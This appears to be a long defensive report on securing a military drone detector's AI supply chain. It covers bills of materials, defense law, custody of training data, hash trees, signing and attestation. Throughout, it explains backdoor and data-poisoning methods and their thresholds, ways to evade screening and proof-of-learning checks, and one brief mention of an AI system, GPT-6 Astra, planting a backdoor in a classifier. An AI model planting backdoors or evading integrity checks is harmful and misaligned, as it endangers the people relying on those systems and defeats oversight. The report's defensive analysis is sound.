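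The right-hand column shows how much of the list is secondhand. The contractor can vouch for the hashes and for its own training run. It is repeating a supplier's account of where 700,000 images came from, and the supplier may be repeating what a labeling firm said. Its only information about the data behind the pretrained model is a phrase from a web page. The images and the pretraining data are also the entry points that an outsider can reach most easily.

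Before awarding the contract, the office can also use gaps in the bills of materials to compare bidders. It might prefer one that names its labeling firms or starts from a pretrained model whose publisher released the training data. If no bidder can fill the gaps, the office at least knows which images to inspect most closely.

### A public model that turns out to be compromised

Suppose researchers report in September that an intruder at the public repository replaced the file for image model 2.1 with a backdoored copy between March 1 and March 10. The program office searches its lists for the model's name and finds it listed for the drone's detector. The download date falls within those ten days, and the hash matches the backdoored copy.

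The hash makes it possible to find only the systems built on the altered file. A search by name and version alone would flag every system built on model 2.1, including those whose developers downloaded the genuine file in January.

A list that goes back only one generation could miss some of them. Imagine that another contractor built a base-security camera from a model that a university had fine-tuned from the compromised copy. This contractor never downloaded model 2.1 and may not know that it is an ancestor. The office can find the camera only if each developer along the way recorded what it started from. If developers recorded their starting point 90% of the time, independently of one another, the office could follow a chain of three links with probability

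0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 73%.

The office gains time by finding the detector. It can ground the drones that carry it, leave the others flying, and send the right file for testing. The office still needs to learn whether the backdoor works. Fine-tuning may have weakened it, although a backdoor partly survived when Gu and colleagues retrained a traffic-sign network on Swedish signs.

All of this depends on someone else discovering and announcing the compromise, and most of the poisoned models in the BadBone experiments passed as clean. A reporting system would at least spread the news of any discovery. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* describes a provision in the House bill for a program to identify, track and remedy AI incidents and vulnerabilities across the Department. The program would in turn depend on bills of materials, because a warning about model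 2.1 is of little use to an office that doesn't know where it has that model.

Lineage entries can also show whether a purchase is legal. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026), section 1532 of that act prohibits the Department from using or acquiring AI from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, among others, and from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Waivers are possible case by case. An American contractor could build a product on a Chinese model and sell it under its own name, and the office would have trouble detecting this without a lineage entry.

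### A poisoned image in a correctly listed dataset

Now suppose the public model was genuine and the attacker works at one of the two labeling firms. He adds 500 aerial photographs of trucks with the patterned panel on their roofs and labels them as empty ground. These photographs make up 0.07% of the supplier's collection. The supplier packages the collection as release 4 and sends it to the contractor, which computes the release's hash and enters it in the list.

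Every entry in that list is true. The collection is release 4, it came from the named supplier, it contains 700,000 images, and two firms labeled them. The hash proves that the office holds the same images as the contractor, including the 500 poisoned ones. A search for known problems returns nothing, because nobody has reported a problem with release 4.

A flawed software component is usually flawed for everyone who uses it, so its name and version are enough to look it up in a catalog of known flaws. Datasets have no such catalog, and a bill of materials that only names a dataset doesn't show which of its photographs are bad. To find them, someone has to examine the images, or at least have a record of who handled each batch and changed its labels.

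The list can still narrow a search once the office suspects a problem. If the office learns that a labeling firm employed a foreign agent, it could use the processing history to find which datasets that firm handled, but only if the supplier named the firm, which it did not do in the drone's list. If another buyer later finds poisoned images in release 4, the office can search by hash to find every model trained on that collection, as in the case of model 2.1.

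A dishonest engineer at the contractor is even harder to catch. He can add the same 500 photographs to the training run without listing them, and nothing in the document will show that the list is false. An outsider would have to compare the list with the training logs, which the engineer may also control. If someone tampers with the weights after training, the office can detect it by checking the file it receives against the recorded hash, as long as the contractor computed the hash before the tampering.

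### How complete and accurate the lists are

There is little measured evidence, and most of it concerns software. *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (Radanliev, Santos and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which different programs for generating software lists produced different results from the same input. The programs use different rules to recognize components and identify dependencies. There is little reason to expect tools to agree more about the origin of a million photographs, which is harder to inspect than software.

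Radanliev and colleagues propose generating the bill of materials automatically while the model runs. They extended CycloneDX with fields for the model file's hash and the training data's sources, and wrote software that records which packages and model files a job loads. The software then looks up known vulnerabilities in public databases and uses hashes to link the job's outputs to the bill of materials. In their tests, they report 98.7% "reproducibility fidelity", 96.2% precision in matching components to known vulnerabilities, and 63% less manual oversight.

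Those figures come from the tool's own developers, who tested it in a simulated research environment on a standard workflow for predicting cancer outcomes. Precision is the share of reported matches that were correct, so a tool can score well on it while overlooking many vulnerabilities. None of the three numbers measures whether a supplier told the truth about its images. The experiment does support the modest claim that software can record the technical parts of a list, such as file hashes and package versions, with less human effort and probably fewer mistakes than a person filling in a form.

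The Department has little experience with AI bills of materials. The Army abandoned its plan for them before it had collected lists that could be checked for completeness.

### Self-declaration, audits and false claims

Under each of these proposals, the contractor writes the list, and an entry may be wrong because the contractor did not know, did not check, or lied. Bynum's amendment would require enough detail for the Department to assess a newly reported risk, but it contains no procedure for verifying the details and no penalty for errors.

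Radanliev and colleagues warn that if a bill of materials is unsigned, an attacker can forge it or insert malicious components without detection. A digital signature shows who issued the list and that nobody has changed it since, but a contractor can still sign a false list.

An audit compares entries with evidence outside the list. For the drone, an auditor could recompute the hashes, compare the training log with the declared datasets, and ask the image supplier for its contracts with the labeling firms. Suppose the list has 200 entries and the auditor checks 30 of them at random. If ten entries are wrong, the auditor has about an 81% chance of checking at least one of them. If only one is wrong, the chance is 15%. A random audit is therefore likely to expose a careless contractor but would probably miss a saboteur who falsified a single line. The auditor could improve the odds by always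 checking the entries that matter most for a backdoor, namely the pretrained model, the outside datasets and the final weights.

Under the False Claims Act, a company that knowingly submits a false claim for payment, or a false record material to such a claim, owes three times the government's losses plus a penalty for each claim. The act treats reckless disregard of the truth as knowledge, and an employee who exposes the fraud can sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the recovery. To benefit from the act, the office should make an accurate list a condition of payment in the contract.

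Liability would probably improve the lists, because a contractor that faces triple damages will write "unknown" where it might otherwise have guessed, and "unknown" is better information than a guess. Liability would do little to stop attackers. If an image supplier deceives a contractor that has no reason to doubt it, the contractor has not knowingly lied. An intelligence officer working inside the contractor does not care about fines on his employer. Lawsuits also come years after the drones have been used.

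### The Army's reversal

The Army was the first service to publicly propose AI bills of materials. In May 2023 Young Bang, then a senior Army acquisition official, met AI companies in Philadelphia to discuss the idea. He told AFCEA that he wanted to know which datasets a developer had used and which parameters it had tested. But he conceded the industry's main objection, that depending on what the Army requested, it would have "the ingredients to potentially backward engineer their algorithm".

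That August he still called the list "critical", but he invited companies to tell him if it amounted to taking their intellectual property. Companies evidently told him it did, and on April 22, 2024, Bang told reporters that the Army would ask for an "AI summary card" instead. Breaking Defense quoted him comparing it to a baseball card with "certain stats about the algorithm". Colin Demarest of C4ISRNET reported that the card would also include the algorithm's intended use.

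The Army still wanted the information for the same reason. At the same briefing Bharat Patel, who led the Army's Project Linchpin, said his questions about open-source models were how someone trained the original, "who touched that model", and whether anyone could have poisoned it. A card with only performance figures and an intended use includes none of this. The drone's card might read "vehicle detector, daylight aerial imagery, 90% of vehicles found", which would leave the office that received the September warning about model 2.1 with nothing to search.

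The companies' objection is stronger for some entries than for others. Developers compete on how they select, mix and prepare data, and on their training settings, so a full training configuration could help a rival. But a hash reveals nothing useful about a private file's contents, and the name of a public pretrained model is hardly a trade secret, though a company may be embarrassed to admit how much of its product it downloaded for free. As far as public accounts show, the Army gave up nearly all of the bill of materials, when it could have kept the lineage and hash entries and either dropped the training settings or asked for them only after an incident.

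The lists also carry a security risk, which companies could fairly have raised. An adversary who obtained a collection of every dataset and pretrained model in military use would know what to poison. Bynum's amendment would have required the Department to issue guidance on storing the lists, with strict access controls, signing, hashing and central repositories. Central storage makes the lists easier to search, but one intrusion could expose all of them.

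Bang's alternative was to rely less on the developer's account. Under Project Linchpin, the Army would validate or retrain outside algorithms in an environment it controlled. By the time of the briefing, Linchpin had awarded Booz Allen Hamilton and Red Hat contracts for vetting tools, worth at most $2 million combined. The Army would still need the bill of materials to learn where the data and the starting model came from.

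### The law as it stands

No federal statute requires a defense contractor to submit an AI bill of materials. Congress addressed a closely related subject in the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026, which became law on December 18, 2025.

U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) gave the Secretary of Defense 180 days, until mid-June 2026, to develop and implement a Department-wide policy on AI cybersecurity. The policy must address model tampering, supply chain attacks and other threats such as jailbreaks. The section's list of threats does not include data poisoning, although Courtney and the Congressional Research Service both say section 1512 covers it.

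The term appears instead in U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), which requires a security framework for AI that the Department acquires. The framework must cover supply chain risks, including data poisoning, as well as insider threats and adversarial tampering. The Secretary must then amend the DFARS, or take similar action, so that contractors follow it. The definition of covered technology includes model weights, source code and the data used in development. The requirements apply to companies under any "contract or other agreement", which seems to include the other transaction agreements that the DFARS does not cover.

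That is enough authority to require a bill of materials, but neither section mentions one. Section 1513 sets a deadline for a progress report to Congress but not for finishing the framework, and it requires the Secretary to weigh security benefits against the drawbacks of slowing AI development. The Department could comply with both sections without asking contractors where their images came from.

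Congress came closest in the explanatory statement that accompanied the act, which says, as Courtney quotes it, that the Department's policies on software bills of materials "should also apply, where feasible," to AI systems. Explanatory statements guide officials but do not bind them as statutes do, and "where feasible" allows broad exceptions. Applying a software policy to an AI system might also produce only a list of its software.

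Section 1512 required the Secretary to report to the Armed Services committees by August 31, 2026, on the Department's AI security practices, the gaps in them and any further authority it needed. The act does not require the Department to publish the report. Three weeks before the deadline, the Washington Examiner's *The Pentagon is cutting red tape* said the report could be important well beyond the Pentagon.

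The same article reports that on July 13 the Department suspended the second phase of its Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, due to start on November 10, and began a review meant to reduce the burden on companies while preserving security. The program certifies how well contractors protect government information on their networks, and the second phase would have made independent assessments much more common. The program has never certified training data, but section 1513 directs the Department to build its AI framework on existing programs, including this one. If assessors had been visiting contractors anyway, the Department could have added a check of AI records to their work. A weaker certification program would leave more of the checking to individual program offices.

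Bynum's amendment would have filled much of the gap in the fiscal 2027 act, but the House probably never voted on it. According to House Rules Committee Democrats' *H.R. 8800* (2026), members could offer only amendments that the committee had approved for debate. The floor schedule in the House Republican Cloakroom's *H.R. 8800* lists sponsors mostly in alphabetical order, and Bynum does not appear between Burlison and Calvert. The House passed its bill on July 22 by 219 votes to 206. Eight days earlier, in a 50–46 vote, the Senate had failed to get the 60 votes it needed to begin debate on its own version.

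As of November 17, Congress still had to negotiate and pass a compromise, and Democrats were about to take control of both chambers, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). Senator Tim Kaine told reporters he expected the policy bill and the defense spending bill to "get resolved at the same time" (Defense Daily, *Kaine*). Negotiators could still add a bill of materials provision to the final text, and a member could propose one again the following year.

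European law goes further for civilian software. According to Zhang and colleagues, the Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to keep their software lists up to date throughout a product's life. It exempts products made exclusively for defense, so a European ministry buying a purpose-built drone detector would also have to rely on its contract.

The American program office can require more in its contract than the amendment would have. Besides advance notice of new versions, the contract can require the download date and hash of every pretrained model, the names of the labeling firms, and access for an auditor. It should allow "unknown" as an answer but require the contractor to explain it. The cost is hard to predict. Courtney gives no estimates for his framework, and the amendment would have required the Department to estimate the cost of adding such lists to its software acquisition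 rules. Hashes and version numbers should cost little, since software can record them during training. Tracing the labels on 700,000 existing photographs back to the people who made them would cost far more, and for older collections the records may no longer exist.

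## Keeping custody of training data

The bill of materials for the drone's detector lists the supplier's 700,000 images on one line, with one hash. If the office's copy differs from the contractor's, the office can't tell from that hash which image changed or who changed it. It needs a chain of custody that tracks each image from the camera to the training run.

The National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) wrote the main official advice on the subject, *AI Data Security* (2025), with the cyber agencies of Australia, New Zealand and Britain. CISA announced the guide on May 22 in *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) and encouraged defense contractors and owners of national security systems to review it. The guide is advice, so an office that wants a contractor to follow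 it has to put its steps in the contract.

### From the camera to the training run

Custody starts when someone takes or buys a photograph. The supplier records where, when and from whom it got the image, and hashes the file before anyone edits it. A hash computed a month later could not be used to detect changes made during that month.

The supplier then lists every file in the collection, with its hash, in a manifest and signs it. The manifest should cover the labels too. Developers often store labels in a separate file, so an attacker could change "truck" to "empty ground" without altering any images.

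Every later change to the data needs its own log entry. NSA, CISA and FBI recommend that whoever revises the data sign the revision, and that anyone who permanently resizes, crops or flips an image store the result as a new entry. When the contractor shrinks the drone photographs, the log should record each photograph's old hash, its new hash and the version of the script used. An auditor can then run the script on a few originals and check whether it produces the same files. For a labeling pass, the log should show who labeled each batch, when, and under which instructions. The agencies want these entries kept in an append-only ledger, a record that people can add to but not rewrite.

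Just before training, a computer hashes the files it is about to use and compares them with the latest signed manifest. If a database fails its certificate check, the agencies advise the developer to abort the training and audit the whole database. The comparison should also flag files that the manifest doesn't list. Otherwise an engineer could add 500 poisoned photographs to the training folder without changing any listed file. Someone other than that engineer has to run the comparison. Even if the files do match, proving that the delivered weights came from this training run takes separate evidence.

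Hashing the data takes little computing. A million photographs of 5 megabytes each come to 5 terabytes, which an ordinary server can hash in a few hours. Most of the effort goes into getting people to log what they do.

### A small hash tree

A manifest can be a plain list of hashes, but a tree of hashes makes changes easier to find. Suppose the collection has four images. The computer hashes each image together with its label, joins the four hashes into two pairs, hashes each pair, and then hashes the two results together. The last hash, called the root, depends on every image and label, so the supplier only has to sign the root. With SHA-256, a standard hash function, the root is 64 characters long.

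| | When the supplier signed | Before training |
|---|---|---|
| Images 1, 2, 3 and 4 | 3f, 91, c4, 07 | 3f, 91, **5e**, 07 |
| Pair 1–2 and pair 3–4 | d2, 68 | d2, **b1** |
| Root | 7a | **e9** |

Between the two dates, someone pasted the patterned panel onto a truck in image 3. The roots differ, so the office knows that something has changed. The hashes for pair 1–2 match and those for pair 3–4 do not, so the office compares the hashes for images 3 and 4 and finds that image 3 has a new one. A tree for a million images has 20 levels of pairing, because 2^20 is just over a million. Once the computer has rebuilt the tree, the office can trace one altered image in about 20 steps.

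To hide the tampering, the attacker would have to sign the new root with the supplier's signing key. He might steal that key, so the office should keep its own copy of the original root.

The structure, known as a Merkle tree, also helps when a supplier refuses to hand over its collection. When it signs the contract, the supplier gives the office only the root. If an auditor later asks for an image, such as number 412,007, the supplier sends that image, its label and 20 hashes, which the auditor can use to recompute the root. The supplier cannot substitute a cleaner photograph, because the root would not match. Radanliev and colleagues use the same structure to tie a model's outputs to its bill of materials.

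### Web images that change after someone lists them

Hashes work best against the expired-domain attack on web datasets, which publishers often distribute only as lists of web addresses with captions. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, call this attack split-view poisoning because the developer downloads a different picture from the one the publisher saw. They calculated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of its roughly 400 million images.

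They also bought a few expired domains from each of ten datasets and logged the requests. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned, though they served no images. To test the attack, they replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained a model that matches images with captions. It misclassified the targeted images 60% of the time. The attack had no trigger, but it needed only 0.00025% of the data, and the attackers could not change the captions. The researchers searched two datasets for signs that anyone had carried out such an attack and found none.

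The remedy is for the publisher to list each picture's hash along with its address, so that the developer's download program can discard any picture that does not match. Six of the datasets now include these hashes. Publishing hashes is not enough, though, if download programs do not check them. Carlini and colleagues examined the six most popular download scripts for each of two older collections of face photographs that already had hashes, and only one script per collection could check them.

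Checking hashes also throws away a lot of harmless data. Of the 3.3 million images in a dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. An image's hash changes even if a website only resizes it. A looser "perceptual" hash tolerates resizing, but an attacker can craft a poisoned image that passes it. A supplier with 700,000 aerial photographs can avoid the problem by storing the files instead of links to them. The drone contractor has less control over the "general images from the web" used to pretrain its model. It can only ask whether the model's publisher checked hashes when downloading the images.

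### Integrity and trustworthiness

A matching hash establishes that nothing has changed since someone signed the manifest, but it provides no evidence that the data was sound when they signed.

Developers train on official Wikipedia snapshots, which the site's operators start on the 1st and 20th of each month and which copy articles in a predictable order. An attacker can therefore vandalize an article minutes before it is copied. Editors may soon repair the live page, but the snapshot keeps the vandalized version, and later hash checks will still match because the snapshot itself hasn't changed. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could get malicious edits into 6.5% of English articles this way if nobody blocked the account. They propose holding the snapshot back while editors review it, and estimated that extending the review from five minutes to a day would raise the share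 of malicious edits that editors reverse from 50% to 90%.

In the drone example, the equivalent is the labeler who adds 500 photographs of mislabeled trucks. If the supplier makes its manifest after labeling, it signs his photographs along with the rest. If it had also signed a manifest before sending the images out, checking the returned images against it would reveal the 500 extra files. The labeler could then only mislabel photographs he had been given, and few of those would show a truck with the trigger panel.

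A dishonest collector is harder to stop because his photographs are already in the first manifest. Carlini and colleagues state that their defenses assume honest publishers. The NSA, CISA and FBI advise buyers to consider requiring a formal certification that a dataset is free of known compromised data, but a dishonest collector would sign it anyway, and so might an honest supplier who did not know the data was compromised.

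### How many poisoned examples an attacker needs

If custody records cannot rule out a few bad images, the office needs to know how few are enough to plant a trigger. Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%, which would make large datasets harder to poison. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption by training 72 language models from scratch. The models ranged from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and the larger ones got proportionally more text. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then the trigger, then random gibberish, to teach the model to produce gibberish after the trigger.

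A hundred poisoned documents were too few to implant the backdoor, but 250 were enough at every model size, although the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The poison made up 0.00016% of the largest models' training text. The result was similar when the researchers fine-tuned an existing model. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on the attack success rate for a given number of poisoned examples.

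Souly and colleagues tested simple behaviors in their pretraining runs: producing gibberish and switching from English to German. They did not test whether the backdoors survive the further training that turns a language model into a usable assistant. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) partly addresses that question. It reports that backdoors planted in models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters survived later clean training with one of the two poison designs tested. But the poison made up 0.1% of the data, a far larger share than in Souly and colleagues' runs.

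The closest thing to a replication is *SilentCall* (2026), which reports 161 fine-tuning runs meant to make one four-billion-parameter language model secretly operate other software. No run succeeded with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up nearly half the data, and success became common from about 1,000. This supports the finding that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data, but the number needed was several times higher than 250, possibly because the behavior is more complicated. *ToxScreen* (2026) is another reason not to treat 250 as a constant. An attack that made models misclassify text succeeded nearly always on two small models, but only 2% to 15% of the time on a model with eight billion parameters.

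These results weaken one piece of the official advice. NSA, CISA and FBI suggest adding clean data to "outnumber" the poisoned samples so that the model "forgets" them. They limit this advice to cases with few poisoned samples, but 250 documents in a very large collection is such a case, and extra clean text did not help there. The agencies published their advice about five months before Souly and colleagues published their results.

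For image models the evidence is mixed:

| Experiment | Model | Poison and result |
|---|---|---|
| *ToxicTextCLIP* (2025) | Matches images with captions | 50 to 75 poisoned samples in a dataset of about 3 million put the attacker's result in the top five over 80% of the time; the trigger was in the text |
| *CIS-BA* (2025) | Object detector | Success rose with the share of poisoned images and leveled off above 0.9% |
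| *BackdoorVLM* (2025) | Answers questions about images | Image triggers that worked poorly at 1% became reliable at about 5% |
| *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models* (2026) | Answers questions about images | Three attacks all failed at 0.1% |

*CIS-BA* is the most relevant to the drone because it targeted a detector. Its trigger was a real-world scene, a person holding an umbrella overhead. If the same share applied to the drone's million images, an attacker would need to poison about 9,000, which would be much harder to hide from a supplier than 250. However, the experiment varied the share of poisoned images, not the amount of clean data, so it doesn't show whether the share or the number matters. The failures at 0.1% are also ambiguous, since 0.1% of a small training set may be only a handful of images. Until someone repeats the experiment of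 Souly and colleagues on detectors, a cautious office should plan its inspection around a few hundred poisoned images.

### Inspecting a million images

Suppose reviewers look at n images chosen at random. Let p be the share of images that are poisoned and r the chance that a reviewer recognizes a poisoned image on seeing it. Then

chance of finding at least one = 1 − (1 − p × r)^n.

With 250 poisoned images in a million, p is 0.00025. If reviewers recognize every poisoned image, a check of 5,000 finds at least one with probability

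1 − (1 − 0.00025)^5,000 ≈ 71%.

This table gives the number of images that reviewers would have to check for a 95% chance.

| Poisoned images in one million | Reviewers recognize all of them | Reviewers recognize one in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 12,000 | 120,000 |
| 1,000 | 3,000 | 30,000 |
| 9,000 | 330 | 3,300 |

At ten seconds per image, one person could check 12,000 images in 33 hours, 120,000 in about eight working weeks, and the whole million in less than a year and a half. That is a small expense for a weapons program, so the main obstacle is recognizing images that have been tampered with.

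The one-in-ten figure is low because honest labelers also mislabel trucks as empty ground. If 2% of all labels are wrong by accident, a sample of 12,000 images contains about 240 accidental errors and three planted ones. A reviewer who only corrects each label will fix the three without realizing what they were. To recognize an attack, the reviewer has to notice that three of the mislabeled trucks have the same panel on the roof.

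Custody records can make the search much smaller. If the log shows that a suspect labeling firm handled 100,000 of the images, and all 250 poisoned ones are among them, checking about 1,200 random images from that batch gives the same 95% chance of finding at least one as checking 12,000 from the full collection. Finding one poisoned image does not remove the other 249, but the office then knows what pattern to search for.

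### Poisoned images with correct labels

In a clean-label attack, the reviewer has no wrong label to notice. The attacker might add the panel's pattern to photographs of bare ground and correctly label them as empty, hoping the detector will learn to associate the pattern with the absence of vehicles and overlook a truck that carries it. If the pattern is faint enough, r is close to zero and more inspection will not help. The NSA, CISA and FBI acknowledge that subtle edits are harder to defend against when they look valid to a human reviewer but are meaningful to a machine.

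Such attacks can involve very few images. The experiments in *Checkerboard* (2026) used 20 poisoned images in a dataset of 50,000, and 20 in another of 162,770. Those images were at most 64 pixels on a side. For images 224 pixels on a side, closer to what a vehicle detector would use, the experiments used 520 poisoned images out of 129,395, which was 40% of the images in the targeted class. A supplier might well notice changes to that large a share of one class.

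Keeping the labels correct can also weaken an attack. In *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification* (2025), an attack on a hate-speech classifier never worked when 0.5% of the training texts were poisoned, and reached only about 60% success at 10%. But on a set of film reviews, poisoning 1% or 2% was enough for nearly complete success. Poisoning more texts makes someone inspecting the data by hand more likely to spot the pattern.

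Software can look for statistical oddities that people cannot see, and *RPP* (2026) compares several screening programs. Eight of them caught between 86% and 100% of poisoned images from the sticker attack of Gu and colleagues. Against Narcissus, a clean-label attack, five of the eight caught fewer than a quarter. The best of the eight caught 92% and wrongly flagged 4.3% of the clean images, which would mean about 30,000 photographs to review in the supplier's collection. It caught only 53% of the images from Sleeper Agent, a different clean-label attack. An office does not know which attack it faces, so it should run several screens and expect many false alarms.

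### Government images and hired labelers

The government can keep better custody of its own 300,000 images than of anything it buys. It can hash the images as they come off the aircraft, store the hashes where the contractor cannot reach them, and check the contractor's copy against them before training. Insiders remain a risk, and NSA, CISA and FBI tell data holders to guard against them from the moment the data arrives.

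An adversary may be able to poison training data without access to the files, by controlling what the camera photographs. If he knows where the drones fly, he could lay panels on bare ground along the route. The government would then collect clean-label poison itself, with correct labels and an unbroken chain of custody. It is uncertain whether this would work, because a truck later placed under such a panel would still look partly like a truck, and the adversary would have to guess which photographs end up in training. The possibility is still a reason to screen government images too.

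Images usually leave the collector's custody for labeling. Souly and colleagues note that developers often hire outside contractors to gather fine-tuning data and that an adversary could infiltrate these contractors, though researchers have studied this route less than the poisoning of web pages. The office could limit what one bad labeler can do by having a second firm label a random tenth of the images, without telling either firm which ones.

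Suppose a labeler has deliberately mislabeled 250 of the supplier's 700,000 images, and two honest firms disagree on about 2% of images. The second firm's 70,000 images would produce about 1,400 innocent disagreements and 25 planted ones. A reviewer checking all 1,425 would see the same panel 25 times. A random sample of that size would probably contain one poisoned image or none. The second labeling adds about a tenth to the labeling bill. The comparison also depends on the two firms being independent, which the office cannot check in the drone's case until the supplier names them.

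## Checking that the delivered weights match the records

Even if the office has a complete bill of materials and an unbroken chain of custody for the drone's million images, it has no proof that the delivered detector came from those images. The contractor could have trained it on other pictures, or someone could have edited the weights afterwards. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) describes the same gap in public repositories, where nothing indicates that an uploaded model matches what its developers intended during training.

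Two attacks on the drone show how the available checks differ. In the first, an intruder could swap the weights for a backdoored copy between the contractor and the depot that loads them onto the drones. In the second, the contractor's dishonest engineer could train the model on his 500 unlisted, mislabeled photographs of trucks and sign the resulting weights.

### Hashes and signatures

To sign a model, the contractor hashes every file in its folder, lists the hashes in a manifest and signs it with a private key. The depot recomputes the hashes and checks the signature with the matching public key. A hash without a signature gives less protection, because an intruder who can replace the weights may be able to replace the hash sent with them.

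*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) presents the main standard for doing this. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes the accompanying software, which requires the user to state whose signature to expect. Otherwise, the depot might accept a file that the intruder had signed. Sigstore normally records signatures in a public log, which a classified program would want to avoid, but the software also works with an organization's own keys.

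NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalog since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. OpenSSF describes a prototype that automatically signs models as they are uploaded to Kaggle, Google's model-sharing site. Checking signatures is less common than signing, and *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) reports that enforcement at download is still manual. The depot therefore needs a loading procedure that rejects any file that fails the signature check.

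The signature should cover the whole folder. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes attacks through templates and other auxiliary files that developers often leave unsigned. A settings file in the detector's folder might translate the model's numerical outputs into labels, and an intruder could edit it so that "truck" becomes "background".

Compression creates another gap because it produces a new file that the contractor's signature does not cover. A drone's computer may be too small for the full detector, so an integrator might store each weight in 4 bits instead of 16. The integrator can sign the compressed file, but that signature only identifies who made it. To confirm that the file came from the signed weights, the office has to repeat the compression and compare the results.

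*What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) tested whether outsiders could use published information to reproduce 198 of the most downloaded compressed language models on Hugging Face. None came with a full record of the compression, because none recorded the software environment. In a trial on four model collections, the published information reproduced none of the 4-bit files. After the researchers supplied two missing details, seven of eight files matched exactly on one type of processor.

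An inexact comparison is risky. Liu and Tsai's statistical test could miss tampering that affected up to about 0.2% of the weights, and a targeted edit evaded it. GPT-6 Astra changed only 0.02% of the weights when it planted a backdoor in a small news classifier. The drone's detector would probably use different compression software, but the contract can require the integrator to record the software's version and settings.

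Signing takes little time, since a computer can hash a model of a few gigabytes in seconds. The buyer still has to trust the contractor and everyone who can use its signing key.

### Attestations from the training system

An attestation adds a signed statement of how the developer produced the file. *Sentry* (2025) describes in-toto, a common format in which the statement lists files and their hashes. For the drone, the contractor's training server could sign a statement that it started from the public model with hash 41ab…, read the two image collections with hashes e09d… and b352…, ran a particular version of the training code and produced the weights with hash 7c1e….

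In-toto and SLSA, a framework that grades how mature a software pipeline's protections are, both come from ordinary software. Standards for models are less settled. Liu and Tsai describe a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force that would record hashes of the original weights, the compressed weights and the compression tool, but it is one individual's proposal. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) points to a more basic problem, the lack of an efficient way to tie a statement about training data to the resulting model. A server can name a dataset in its attestation without proving that it trained on that dataset and nothing else.

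The buyer therefore has to trust whoever runs the training server. If the dishonest engineer controls it, he can make it sign a false statement. This would be harder if a separate team ran the server and the server itself hashed every image it read. Setting this up takes engineering work but adds little to each later training run.

### Protected hardware and cryptographic proofs

Some processors can run a job in a trusted execution environment, a sealed area designed to keep the machine's operator from reading or changing what is inside. The chip signs a statement of which program ran on which inputs. NVIDIA's H100 offers this feature and is a GPU, the type of processor that does most AI training. The engineer could still feed in his 500 photographs, but the data hash in the signed statement would not match the one in the records.

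This moves much of the buyer's trust from the contractor's staff to the chip's designer and manufacturer. Someone also has to review the training program, because the chip will sign an accurate statement even about a program that plants a backdoor. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) notes that protected training runs more slowly, and that an attacker who extracts the signing key from even one GPU destroys the guarantee. *OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) cites work showing that AI jobs in protected hardware still face attacks through the processor's internal behavior or the host machine. A foreign intelligence service with an engineer in the contractor's server room might manage such an attack.

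A cryptographic proof would remove the need to trust the chip. The contractor would prove mathematically that the declared training steps led to the delivered weights, and the office could check the proof without seeing the images. Producing such proofs can be very slow. Srivastava and colleagues cite a system that took 22 minutes to prove one training step on 16 images for a standard image network. Training the drone's detector takes 40 passes through a million images, or 2.5 million steps of that size, which would take about 105 years to prove at that rate. Another system needs less than a second per step for a network with 10 million parameters, which would cut the total to about a month if the detector were that small. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) still describes work on proofs of training as early formal definitions and prototypes.

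### Why a second run gives different weights

The office could also repeat some or all of the training itself. Comparing hashes usually wouldn't be enough to check the result, because even an honest second run usually produces a different file. Computers round the result of nearly every calculation, so the final weights depend on the order of the steps, which can vary between runs.

*OPEN-1B* (2026) explains that a training run can repeat exactly on the same GPU but give a different result on another type. A GPU splits a long sum into thousands of parts, and different models of GPU combine the parts in different orders, which can change how the total is rounded. For example, if a computer that keeps four digits adds 0.4 to 1,000, it rounds the result back to 1,000, and adding another 0.4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 0.4s first, it gets 0.8, and adding that to 1,000 gives 1,000.8,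 which rounds to 1,001.

Training magnifies such differences because each step starts from the weights the previous step produced. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) cites an experiment in which changing one bit of the starting weights led to vastly different final models. A mismatch between the office's hash and the contractor's may therefore have an innocent cause.

One response is to accept small differences, as in *Proof-of-Learning*, a 2021 scheme in which a checker retrains short stretches of the run and accepts the developer's weights if they are close enough to its own. Su and colleagues tested how much an attacker could do within such a limit. They set the limit from the differences between honest runs, then had a dishonest trainer push the model toward chosen errors as hard as the limit allowed. On an image classifier, 60% of the chosen errors succeeded even when the checker compared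 weights after every step. When it compared them every ten steps or less often, all of the errors succeeded. Under the same rule, at most 11% succeeded on one of the language models.

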